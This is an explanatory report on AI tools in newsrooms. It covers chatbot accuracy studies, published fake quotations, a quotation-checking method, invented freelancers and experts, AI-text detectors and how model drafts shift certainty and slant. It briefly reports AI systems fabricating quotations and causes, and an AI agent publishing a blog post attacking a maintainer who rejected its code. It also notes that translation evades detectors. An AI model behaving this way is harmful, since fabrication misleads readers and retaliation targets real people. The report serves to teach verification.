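On the BBC's questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the two rounds used somewhat different questions and product versions. The share with significant trouble separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Because results can change this quickly, a newsroom should not apply the 45% figure, which describes free products in mid-2025, to a paid tool in late 2026.

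Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant errors in a quotation, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Some quotations had no source, and others were worded correctly but attributed to the wrong person. For example, ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, although the article it cited named her.

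Chatbots have done better in newer tests, at least on simple facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in February 2026, usually within a day of publication. Four of them scored over 90%, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. That model had written the questions, which may have helped it slightly. On one day's questions in April, the best systems scored 11–13% lower without answer options to choose from. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi, compared with about 90% in the other five languages, partly because the models relied on English-language pages that gave different details.

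More than 70% of the errors came from retrieval, when a system found the wrong page or no relevant one. Models that found the right article nearly always extracted the right answer. The TikTok study found many errors even though the tools had the documents, but its task was to summarize arguments, which requires selecting what matters and identifying who said it. That is harder than looking up a date or a death toll in a known article.

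Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some questions to make their premise false. Models that had answered 88–96% of the normal questions correctly got only 19–70% of the altered ones right. A reporter can easily include a false premise by accident. If she asks why Marsh blamed the roof, when Marsh blamed the boiler, she may get a fluent explanation involving the roof. She would do better to ask what Marsh blamed.

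Two more tests from 2026 had mixed results. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated figures as current or gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. None of these studies used the EBU's grading, so they can't show how far its 45% figure has fallen.

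### How a paraphrase ends up inside quotation marks

When a newspaper puts words in quotation marks, it asserts that somebody used those words. A model generates quotations token by token, like all its text, so an exact copy isn't guaranteed even when the source is in its context window. It will often copy the words exactly, but it may also put quotation marks around a good paraphrase.

*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) measured how often a small model that drafts education plans for children with special needs copied quotes exactly. The model's output had a field named "raw_quote" for the parent's words, but the label did not guarantee an exact copy. Before the model was trained for this task, 25% of its quotes matched the interview exactly, and after training, 81% did. The interviews were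 synthetic and the model was far smaller than ChatGPT, so a newsroom's rates would differ.

Three cases from 2026 show how such text got into print.

On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, popular software for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected code from an AI agent, and a blog post attacking him had then appeared under the agent's name. The article attributed sentences to his blog that he had never written, including one about "the boundary between human intent and machine output".

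Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reproduces an account by Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the article. He was adding material from Shambaugh's latest post to a draft and tried an experimental tool, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, to extract "relevant verbatim source material". The tool would not process the post because it described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, he said he was ill and rushing, and accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase in place of a real quotation.

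In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh suspected a different cause. His blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text, so he thought a model had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes. If Edwards's account is right, the error occurred even though ChatGPT had the full text of the post.

Nobody searched the blog post for the quotations before publication, though the post was public and Edwards had just copied it. Shambaugh, whom Ars Technica had not contacted, noticed the error himself. The site withdrew the article the same day, saying that the article broke a written policy on AI. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that the site later dismissed Edwards.

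The *New York Times* made a similar mistake with a speech. On 14 April, an article by its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of the Conservative Party, as calling members of parliament who had changed parties "turncoats". The article said he had made the remark in a March speech and had told them to resign and stand in by-elections. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* reports that a reader named Iris questioned the quotation on Bluesky the next day, after looking up Poilievre's March speeches and failing to find it.

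The newspaper corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after that message. In a note that Willison (2026) reprints, its editors explained that an unnamed AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked the tool's output. That would have meant finding the March speech, as Iris had tried to do.

In *AI in journalism*, Tobitt (2026) prints the false quotation and its replacement, which comes from a speech in April. In the real quotation, Poilievre proposes letting constituents petition to remove a member who switches parties, which is a different policy from telling members to resign. Unless he had also called for resignations elsewhere, the *Times* misreported his position as well as his words.

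Peter Vandermeersch made errors for months. He was a fellow in journalism and society at Mediahuis, where he had previously edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish arm, and he wrote a newsletter on the press and democracy. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he says he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook", presumably NotebookLM, which made the fewest errors in the TikTok study. He had the tools summarise reports and wrote from the summaries, trusting that they were accurate.

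Menno van den Bos, a journalist working for NRC, could not trace quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. According to Euronews (2026), there were dozens of these quotations, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. Vandermeersch wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), by one of the people he misquoted, rejects that explanation. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations from eight people to a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, but none of them appeared in it, so there was nothing to paraphrase. Searching the issue for their names would have exposed the problem without any need to check the wording of the quotations.

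Vandermeersch also admits that he knew some of the quotations were wrong and did not correct them. Mediahuis suspended him from his fellowship in March.

A missing source can have the same result. Tobitt reports that in May the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* removed seven paragraphs from an article. A journalist had wanted an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier story, but the tool did not receive the story. It produced made-up results, some attributed to experts who did not exist. A document tool should therefore list the files it read, and the reporter should check that the right one is listed before reading the answer.

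These cases can't show how common the error is, because they became public only after the person quoted, a reader or another journalist checked the quotation. False quotations that nobody checks go uncounted. Bland ones are probably the least likely to be discovered, since neither the speaker nor the reader has much reason to object.

### A check for quotations

A simple program can make the comparison that was missing in these cases. It matches text character by character or word by word and does not use a model, so it can't invent a match. The reporter supplies the quotation and the full transcript or document, never a summary. The check then runs as follows:

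1. Normalise both texts. Put everything in lower case, give apostrophes a single form, remove other punctuation except inside numbers, and replace line breaks and double spaces with single spaces. Leave the words themselves alone.
2. If the draft has an ellipsis or interrupts the quotation with "she said", split it there and treat each piece separately.
3. Search the transcript for the exact string. If it is there, read who is speaking and the lines on either side.
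4. If it is not there, find the most similar stretch of the transcript and measure the difference.
5. Play the recording of that stretch. Then correct the quotation or the transcript, whichever is wrong. If no similar stretch exists, take the quotation out until someone finds a source for it.

A suitable measure for the fourth step is edit distance, the smallest number of single-word substitutions, insertions and deletions that turn one text into another. Let the quotation have *m* words and the transcript *n*. D(i, j) is the smallest number of changes that turn the first *i* words of the quotation into some stretch of the transcript ending at word *j*. The program fills in a grid with these rules:

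D(0, j) = 0 and D(i, 0) = i

D(i, j) = the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1 and D(i−1, j−1) + c

Here c is 0 if word *i* of the quotation is the same as word *j* of the transcript, and 1 otherwise. Setting D(0, j) to 0 lets the match start anywhere in the transcript. The smallest value of D(m, j) is the distance, and the j where it occurs is where the closest stretch ends.

Suppose the reporter interviews Marsh and asks a model to pull out the best quotations. It returns: "If the grant comes through, we'll open it again." After normalisation, the program compares these two lines:

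- Quotation: if the grant comes through we'll open it again
- Transcript: if the grant comes through we'd look at it again but i wouldn't count on it

The exact search finds no match. The closest stretch of the transcript ends at "again" and has a distance of 3, because matching it means changing "we'll" to "we'd", changing "open" to "look", and adding "at". That is 3 changes to a 9-word quotation, or 33%. The recording matches the transcript. Marsh had offered to reconsider, but in the model's version she promises to reopen the pool.

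The distance measures changes in wording, which are a poor guide to changes in meaning. In an EBU study example about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, head of the union Unite, as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The BBC article it cited had "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Over the full 14-word quotation the distance is 9, or 64%, yet the two versions mean nearly the same thing. Deleting "not" from a sentence produces a distance of only 1 but reverses the meaning. No threshold is therefore low enough for the program to approve a near match by itself. A newsroom can still use the distance to sort the quotations it needs to check, because a small distance often comes from a transcription slip and a large one from a paraphrase or an invention.

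The check will flag some sound quotations, perhaps because the transcription software misheard the speaker or the reporter removed an "er". A translated quotation will never match the original interview, so someone has to check the words in the original language and then check the translation.

False negatives, where a bad quotation passes, are harder to deal with. Suppose the draft reads: "We'd look at it again," Marsh said of the pool. The program finds the exact string and reports no difference. But Marsh made the offer conditional on a grant and told people not to count on it, and the draft leaves out both the condition and the warning. Only a person who reads or hears the whole sentence will catch the omission, so the third step continues after a match.

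An exact match also doesn't prove that the right person said the words, as with Svyrydenko's remark, or that the speaker meant them seriously. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France segment as reporting. Checking a quotation against another news article shows only whether the two articles agree. The false Shambaugh quotations would have matched Ars Technica's article exactly until the site took it down.

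Some tools try to prevent altered quotations instead of detecting them. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system for searching research papers that builds its answers from extracted passages, a result described in the title as "hallucination-free". If software copies the passages directly from the file, a model can't reword them. Such a tool would not have produced "we'll open it again", but it could still have returned "we'd look at it again" without the rest of the sentence.

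## Contributors and experts who do not exist

Checking a quotation against a transcript works only if the interview took place. An editor who buys a freelance article seldom sees a transcript and generally trusts that the people in the article exist. In 2025 and 2026, several newsrooms found that the writer also did not exist, or at least was not the person named in the byline.

### What a polished pitch used to prove

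Editors have long treated effort as a rough sign of good faith. A stranger who studied the magazine, delivered 2,000 clean words and answered every query had put in days of work, and few people would do that to cheat a publication out of a small fee. Some reporters invented sources anyway, but fabrication was a poor way to make money.

Fabricating a freelance article takes much less time with a generative AI model. Business Insider reportedly pays a fee of $230, according to Tobitt (2025) in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles*. If a fabricator sells one pitch in every 100, and writes by hand at two hours a pitch and 20 hours for the article, they would earn about a dollar an hour. With a model, at two minutes a pitch and 40 minutes for the article, they would earn nearly $58 an hour.

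The pay is even more attractive to writers in low-wage countries. Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of the Toronto magazine The Local, points out that a terrible word rate in the United States can be decent pay elsewhere. He adds that AI hides the gaps in geography and cultural knowledge that might once have exposed a distant writer.

In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, a desk head at a British tabloid described "a blizzard" of AI pitches, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports an influx at science publications. A quick revision no longer shows that a writer is committed. In Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, an editor recalls pointing out several impossible claims in a 3,000-word article and receiving a second draft within about three hours.

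### How editors found out

In May 2025, Wired published an article by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry inside video games such as Minecraft. It featured Jessica Hu, described as a 34-year-old wedding officiant in Chicago, who does not appear to exist. Blanchard answered the editor's notes promptly, and Wired ran the article without the fact-check or senior editor's review that it says first-time contributors should generally get.

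Wired began to have doubts only when it tried to pay Blanchard, who could not supply the details the payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-text detectors, and both rated it as probably human. The editor then looked more closely at the story's details, the head of the research desk investigated, and Wired withdrew the article two weeks after publication.

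In its public note, Wired said only that the article did not meet its standards, so other newsrooms had little reason to check their own Blanchard articles. Business Insider had published two of her personal essays in April, including one about having a first child at 45. It removed them in August, two and a half hours after Tobitt raised doubts about the author. A wider review followed, and Business Insider eventually took down 38 essays over concerns about their authors' identity or truthfulness.

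Blanchard's pitch to Dispatch, a new magazine for long reportage, failed the first check, a search for the town where it was set. She offered a report from Gravemont, supposedly a former mining town in Colorado where investigators trained on human remains, but the editor, Jacob Furedi, could find no such town. Blanchard told him that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had learned about it partly through public records requests. Furedi asked to see the requests, but she didn't address this in her reply.

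*We unknowingly published an AI column by a fake author*, from the Mississippi Free Press, describes another case in which payment exposed the writer. On 7 April 2026, the non-profit site ran a column about gig work under the name Joseph Wales. Opinion editor Kevin Edwards became suspicious when the invoice arrived in a different name. He found that the social media links in the writer's emails were dead. He then searched for the name and a company on the résumé and reached another editor, who had caught the same writer before publishing anything. The portrait was also AI-generated. Edwards then found a batch of similar columns from other invented authors among his recent submissions.

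Ordinary fact-checking would probably not have exposed Wales. The column describes front porches in the Mississippi Delta and two daughters waiting for ice cream, but it names no neighbour, town or employer. It cites "different studies" for the claim that over a third of US workers do gig work. A fact-checker could have confirmed that figure without learning anything about who wrote the column.

In September 2026, Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, removed an article by "Daniel Robson" because it could not resolve concerns about the contributor's identity. Kestler-D'Amours (2026) reports in *Canadian websites take down articles written by suspected fake, AI-generated persona* that several other Canadian sites also took down articles under that name, saying that nobody could verify Robson's identity and that AI had probably generated it. An editor who cannot verify a contributor's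 identity can act without first proving how the text was produced.

### Experts who never send an invoice

People who invent experts usually want press mentions rather than fees. A company supplies a fake doctor to answer journalists' requests for comment, and the resulting articles name the company or link to its website. The links can raise the site in search results. Because nobody pays the expert, newsrooms never run the payment check that exposed Blanchard and Wales.

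Dr Eleni Nicolaou appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, in outlets including Vice, Forbes and Glamour. She claimed to be an art therapist from Cyprus and was the "expert in residence" of a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Her subjects ranged from crying therapy to wall colours that calm dogs. Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no trace of her practice, and her online profiles all led back to the kit seller. She did not answer requests to verify her identity. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, removed her profile.

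In April 2025, the trade publication Press Gazette had investigated a similar case, a widely quoted psychologist called Santini whose main online presence was on the website of a sex toy company. She was on no UK professional register, said she was "unable to take calls", and did not reply when asked for proof of her qualifications. The missing registration is a warning sign but not proof of fraud, because anyone in Britain can use the title "psychologist" on its own, although the law protects titles such as "clinical psychologist".

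Earlier appearances helped these people get new ones. Fast Company Middle East's *How an AI-generated ‘expert’ sank into media deadlines* describes a supposed therapist called Sophie Cress, who offered a freelance reporter her expertise and a list of links to articles. Blanchard likewise had bylines in at least six publications to show editors. One editor who had rejected her told Tobitt's readers that he might have fallen for the pitch if he had seen those bylines first. The samples she had sent at his request were two scholarly papers with her name pasted over the real authors' names on the first page, but another surname was still at the top of the later pages.

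### Comparing the signals

A case from Toronto shows why a phone call is not enough to verify a contributor. Hune-Brown had commissioned an article on private medicine from Victoria Goldiee, who said she had already done several interviews. Tobitt recounts that a doctor on her list of interviewees and people quoted in her earlier articles all said they had never spoken to her. When Hune-Brown then phoned Goldiee, somebody answered, but he suspected that every reply was a lie. The Guardian and three other publications removed her articles.

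| Signal | Whom it exposed | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Blanchard at Wired and Wales, both after publication | Unpaid experts, and fabricators whose invoice matches the byline |
| Past editors | Wales, whom another editor had already caught | A writer who fooled the earlier editors too |
| Records of the events | Blanchard at Dispatch, before a commission | Personal essays, which may leave no records |
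| The people quoted | Goldiee, before publication at The Local | Accomplices, or false contacts that the writer supplies |
| A live call | Nobody by itself, though it added to the doubts about Goldiee | A real person who invented the interviews |

Payment details exposed two of the writers, but too late, because newsrooms normally pay after accepting or publishing an article. Editors would have had the same doubts earlier if they had asked for these details when commissioning. They can check records of the events sooner, which also tests the story itself. This check suits reportage best, which is probably why Furedi thought Blanchard could get away with an opinion piece but not with an article about visiting a town.

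Contacting the people quoted is the most direct check, as long as the editor finds them independently. When the Toronto magazine The Grind questioned writers about suspicious food articles, some supplied fake phone numbers and addresses for their interviewees. A matching name also does not confirm the source. Blanchard quoted Kayla Reed, described as a Disneyland content creator with more than 100,000 followers. Tobitt searched for the name and found a woman with 230 followers who had once posted about taking her children to Disneyland.

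One editor accidentally tested Blanchard while rejecting a vague pitch. The editor described a hypothetical interviewee to show what the magazine wanted, and Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with that person.

### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model, using a quantity called perplexity:

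perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i before seeing it. If every token had a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2, and if each had a probability of 1/20, it would be 20. Models tend to pick likely tokens, so their text tends to have low perplexity. But so does some human writing, such as a court report full of stock phrases or an essay by someone who keeps to common words in a second language.

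Developers train other detectors on examples of human and machine-written text, often on the same subjects. These detectors learn many small differences in wording and structure, and they may classify texts well without being able to point to any one sentence as proof. Pangram, a commercial detector, also labels a text as mixed when some segments look human and others look machine-written.

Pangram's published error rates are very low. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), the audit behind the 9.1% estimate, used Pangram. The paper cites the company's reported false positive rate of 0.001% on news text and a rate of 0.08% from a separate test by Jabarian and Imas. The second rate is 80 times the first but still means fewer than one wrong flag per 1,000 human texts. Some of the audit's researchers work for Pangram,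 so the outside figure is safer to plan with.

Russell and colleagues also compared Pangram with a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's human labels but only 78.4% of its AI-generated labels. The researchers think the two products treat mixed texts differently. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since both could be wrong about the same article, but an editor who gets a flag from one detector could well get a clean result from another.

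These tests date from 2025. Detectors may miss text from new language models, so the share of machine-written text they catch can fall quickly. The false positive rate depends on how people write and should be steadier, unless the company changes the detector or people start to write more like models. If AI fabricated the story, as Wired concluded, Wired's two clean results in 2025 were false negatives.

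Translation can also hide machine writing. When Russell and colleagues had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, the average AI score fell by 13%, and articles went from flagged to unflagged by Pangram much more often than the reverse. This is mildly reassuring for a foreign reporter who writes her own article and has software translate it, but it also suggests a way for a fabricator to get past the detector.

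### What a flag is worth

A false positive rate is the share of human texts that a detector flags. An editor looking at a flagged article wants to know something else, namely how likely the flag is to be right, and that also depends on how many submissions are machine-written. Let p be that share, s the share of machine-written texts that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. Then:

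share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Of 1,000 submissions to an invented opinion page, 50 are machine-written. The detector catches 45 of them.

| | False positive rate 0.08% | False positive rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written, flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Human, flagged | 0.76 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 98% | 70% |

At the higher rate, 19 people are wrongly flagged, and the score does not distinguish them from the 45 flagged correctly. Flags are less reliable when machine writing is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 submissions were machine-written and the detector caught 9, about 92% of flags would be right at the lower rate but only 31% at the higher one. A flag on a regular contributor's work therefore deserves less trust than a flag on a pitch from a stranger.

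A submission correctly flagged as machine-written may still come from a real person. Suppose 10 of the 50 machine-written submissions come from invented people and the other 40 from real people who had a model polish their drafts. If the detector catches 90% of each group, it flags 9 invented people and 36 real ones. An editor who treated these 45 correct flags as proof of fraud would be wrong 36 times, or four times in five.

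Whether using a model counts as misconduct depends on the publication's rules. Tobitt reports that in August 2026 Pangram rated a *Financial Times* column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann as 79% AI. AI had condensed a longer draft, and the newspaper added a note saying that this broke its code. Pangram rated a *Wall Street Journal* column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI. Druckenmiller said he had used AI but denied that it wrote the whole column, and the opinion editor defended the column as his genuine view.

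Detectors also cannot tell whether the events in an article happened. An invented interview typed by hand can pass, and an accurate story may be flagged because the reporter had a model tidy her English. Confirming the writer's identity does not establish the facts either. A real freelancer produced the *Chicago Sun-Times* summer reading list, but some of the books on it did not exist. If a detector flags an article, the newsroom should do no more than ask the writer for notes and contact the people quoted. It should do the same for first-time contributors who are not flagged, because a clean result proves so little.

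### Checking identity without shutting people out

Edwards wrote that he regretted having to treat new writers with such suspicion. The Mississippi Free Press now focuses on recruiting freelancers through local networks and puts more emphasis on Mississippi topics. The policy should help, because editors can ask people in those networks about a writer. But it favours writers who already know someone in them, and a good reporter abroad may never get a reply.

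Rejecting contributors who have little online presence could exclude more real writers than fake ones, though nobody seems to have counted them. Suppose 10 of a newsroom's 1,000 contributors were invented. A rule that caught 9 of those but also affected 5% of the 990 real people would turn away about 50 real contributors. Some would be beginners. Others might have deleted their accounts for safety, such as an exiled journalist whose relatives still live under the government she writes about.

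The payment signals also have innocent explanations. A writer in a country with poor banking links may need PayPal, and anyone with a pen name may send an invoice that doesn't match the byline. Editors can fairly ask where a writer is when an article describes the inside of a Toronto restaurant, as one of The Grind's did, but being in Lagos is little reason to doubt a writer offering a story about Lagos.

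Asking a contributor for evidence of the reporting is often fairer than asking for evidence of status. A freelancer might offer an interview with a retired lifeguard who says the pool's boiler has been failing for years. The editor can ask for the recording and reach the lifeguard through the swimming club, using a number the freelancer did not supply. An unknown writer can pass this check without a degree, a LinkedIn page or an earlier byline. The check takes time, so the editor can save it for articles she wants to buy.

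Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor who received many AI-generated pitches, told fellow editors that she had begun asking writers for their interviewees' identification. This makes sources harder to invent, but real sources who need protection, such as a teenager waiting for mental health treatment or a council worker leaking a survey, may refuse to hand over a passport. A call from the editor would often be enough, and where a source fears exposure, the writer and editor can agree on who learns the name.

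A newsroom can verify the identity of a writer at risk without publishing their real name. One senior editor could look at an identity document during a video call and keep no copy, so that a later hack would not expose it. Because software can imitate a face and forge a document, it is also useful to ask someone who has worked with the writer in person, such as a former editor or a press freedom group. The article can then use a pseudonym and tell readers that it does.

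Experts who volunteer to comment rarely have such reasons to hide. A reporter can look up the therapist on a professional register or a clinic's own website and ring the number listed there. If nobody can confirm who she is, the reporter can leave her out of an article about wall colours for anxious dogs.

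## Drafting and rewriting articles

By this stage the reporter on the pool story has found real people to quote and checked their words against her recordings. She can write the article herself or have a model draft it, which usually takes five steps:

1. She collects her material, such as notes, an interview transcript or the council's press release.
2. She or an editor gives it to the model with a prompt that sets the length, the angle and the newspaper's house style.
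3. The model writes a draft.
4. The reporter or an editor compares the draft with the material and corrects it.
5. An editor approves the article and publishes it.

A press release is already continuous prose. Notes are fragments, so the model has to supply whatever joins them.

### What a model can do to a page of notes

Suppose the reporter types up these invented notes:

1. Marsh, by phone: pool shuts 30 Sept. Repairs "could be up to" £2.4m. Might get a grant, "wouldn't count on it".
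2. Asked for survey Monday. Not here yet.
3. Boiler out twice since January (Marsh). Is that the reason? Ask.
4. Swimming club secretary: about 200 members. Has heard the land may go for housing. Nothing in writing.
5. School lessons: where will they go? Council to ring back.

She asks for a short article in house style, with a strong opening and a clear explanation of why the council is closing the pool. A model might write:

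> The council will close its swimming pool on 30 September after a survey found that repairs would cost £2.4 million. Repeated boiler failures forced the decision, which councillors hope will protect other services. The closure will leave 200 club members without a pool, and the site is expected to make way for housing. Schools will move their lessons to nearby pools.

The date, the cost, the number of members and the boiler failures all appear in the notes. But six phrases go beyond them:

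| Draft | Notes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "a survey found" | The survey has not arrived | Invents a source for Marsh's figure |
| "would cost" | "could be up to" | Removes doubt |
| "forced the decision" | A question the reporter still has to ask | Adds a cause |
| "hope will protect other services" | Nothing | Adds a motive |
| "is expected to make way for housing" | A rumour the secretary heard | Turns a rumour into a forecast |
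| "to nearby pools" | The council has not rung back | Fills a gap |

The draft also leaves out the grant, the only thing in the notes that might save the pool.

Each of these changes makes the text more like the published reports in models' training data, which usually explain why a council acted and what will happen next. Here the prompt made the problem worse because it included a request for a reason that the reporter did not yet have.

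She can write "not known, leave out" beside each open question and tell the model to end every sentence with the number of the note that supports it. The sentence about schools would then stand out, because no note supports it. The sentence about housing might still cite note 4, so she also has to read the note.

### How often doubt disappears

In Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, the removal of doubt has a measure. The researchers took 397 sentences that reported scientific findings and asked models to rewrite each one as if for the *New York Times*. Another model then compared every rewrite with its original, without knowing which was which, and judged whether one expressed more certainty. The first five models they tested changed the level of certainty in 44% to 75% of the sentences. Larger versions did not solve the problem:

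| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The Claude and Gemini models mostly strengthened claims. They tended to open with phrases such as "Researchers have" and to choose firmer verbs such as "discovered". The full-size GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, which can also mislead readers if the evidence is solid.

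News stories that journalists had written about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases. This comparison is rough because the journalists were not following the same instruction and may have had more than one sentence to work from. People also disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, and agreement among the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The judge model matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did, so its scores are more useful for comparing systems than as exact error rates.

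Better prompts helped only partly. Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these instructions cut the average share of changed sentences from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty mostly balanced the errors, so that models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it. Making the models always choose the most likely next token increased the distortion, although an editor might expect this setting to be safer.

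A newsroom could ask a second model to compare the draft with the notes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) tested how well this works when a model has also reworded the surrounding text. In each of 80 passages, he changed one expression, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all". A model then rewrote the rest of the passage but kept the altered sentence word for word. Four models, including the one that did the rewriting, judged whether each altered version preserved the original meaning.

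DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when only the one expression had changed, and 60 of 77 after the wider rewrite. In one case its output identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the passage. With a short checklist instructing the judges to check qualifications, frequency, scope and causes, DeepSeek wrongly approved 1 of 78. Gemma 4, the worst of the four judges, still wrongly approved 19 of 80 with the checklist.

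The checklist is cheap enough to use on every draft, but Kaliutau did not test how many accurate paraphrases it would reject. With the checklist, one AI judge, GLM 5.3 Flash, rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only a heading had changed. An editor can also compare the original phrase and the new sentence side by side, which makes a change from "could be up to" to "would" easy to see.

### Slant in a rewrite

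A draft can keep every fact and every hedge and still favour one side. In *Recognizing Is Not Reversing*, Liu (2026) distinguishes slant in wording, in who appears as the actor, and in the order of the facts. In the pool story, an editor could write "axe" instead of "close", write "the pool will close" instead of "Marsh will close the pool", or mention the savings before the swimmers.

Liu had a model slant 60 news articles in these ways without adding or removing facts, which produced 540 versions. Three other models then had to identify the slant in each version and rewrite it to remove as much of the slant as possible. They kept most of the facts, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but undid only 4% to 7% of the planted changes. Even when a model correctly named the type and direction of the slant, it reversed only 75 of 1,052 changes. Changes in the order of facts were the hardest to undo,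 with 1% to 4% reversed. These percentages count only planted changes, so they don't reflect other ways a model may have made an article fairer.

Press releases supplied much of the British news that Lewis and colleagues studied, and a model asked to rewrite one neutrally may keep its order of facts. A council's release might open with the money saved and leave the closing date until the fourth paragraph. The model may replace "tough but responsible decision" with plainer words and still put the savings first. The reporter would do better to choose the order of the facts before the model starts writing.

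A press release also supplies one side's vocabulary. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that contested terms and built-in assumptions in a question shifted models' political answers, usually towards the position the question implied. The experiment didn't test rewriting, but a reporter who pastes a press release into a model gives it the same kind of cue.

An editor can unintentionally introduce slant by asking a model to make an article more engaging. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had GPT-4o mini do this with 13,508 *New York Times* articles. On a ten-point scale of political divisiveness, the median score rose from 6 to 7, while the mean rose only from 5.5 to 5.9. When the researchers asked for less engaging versions, the mean fell to 3.1. The same model rewrote and scored the articles, although its scores for about 1,000 originals agreed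 fairly well with people's. The researchers then trained a different model to increase engagement while limiting divisiveness. Its rewrites were more engaging without a significant rise in divisiveness, so newsrooms can avoid this side effect, but they have to check for it.

Models can also change a text's voice when asked only to tidy it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three older models rewrote texts by writers whose politics were known. Software that guesses a writer's party then labelled more of them Democrats, even when they were Republicans, across different rewriting prompts. The result concerns style, since a column against a tax can sound more like a Democrat's and still oppose the tax. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essay revisions by people and by GPT-5 mini. The model changed the meaning more, and mostly in the same direction,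 even when the prompt asked for minimal edits.

An AI draft may also describe groups of people less well, though the evidence for this is thinner. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, compared about 600 paragraphs from opinion articles. The paragraphs that a detector classed as machine-written named fewer people, nationalities and groups, and contained more modifiers such as adjectives and adverbs. In the pool story, a draft might mention "concerned residents" instead of the swimming club's secretary. The paragraphs came from different articles, so the study cannot show that a model removed any names.

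With tighter instructions, models can make slanted text more acceptable to the other side. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested this on ten headlines and short descriptions from the opinion pages of MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. The prompts contained eight rules and three worked examples. One experiment let the model change only words, and another also let it change the framing. The rewrites made readers more receptive across party lines, but models overestimated their effect. An editor should therefore ask readers who disagree with the newspaper, rather than the model, whether a rewrite is fair, although their approval would not show that it is accurate.

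### The rewrite desk in Cleveland

The Plain Dealer, Cleveland's largest newspaper, has organised a desk around drafting articles from notes. Its editor, Chris Quinn, says the newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71. In January 2026 he hired Joshua Newman as an "AI rewrite specialist". The job title refers to the rewrite desks of older newspapers, where journalists wrote up notes that reporters phoned in from the field and could ask them about anything missing.

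The Washington Post's *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human* (2026) describes how the new desk works. A reporter sends typed notes and quotations to Newman, who prompts an in-house version of ChatGPT, reviews its draft, and returns it to the reporter for a final check. The desk mostly produces short, simple stories from three counties around the city, including some rewritten press releases.

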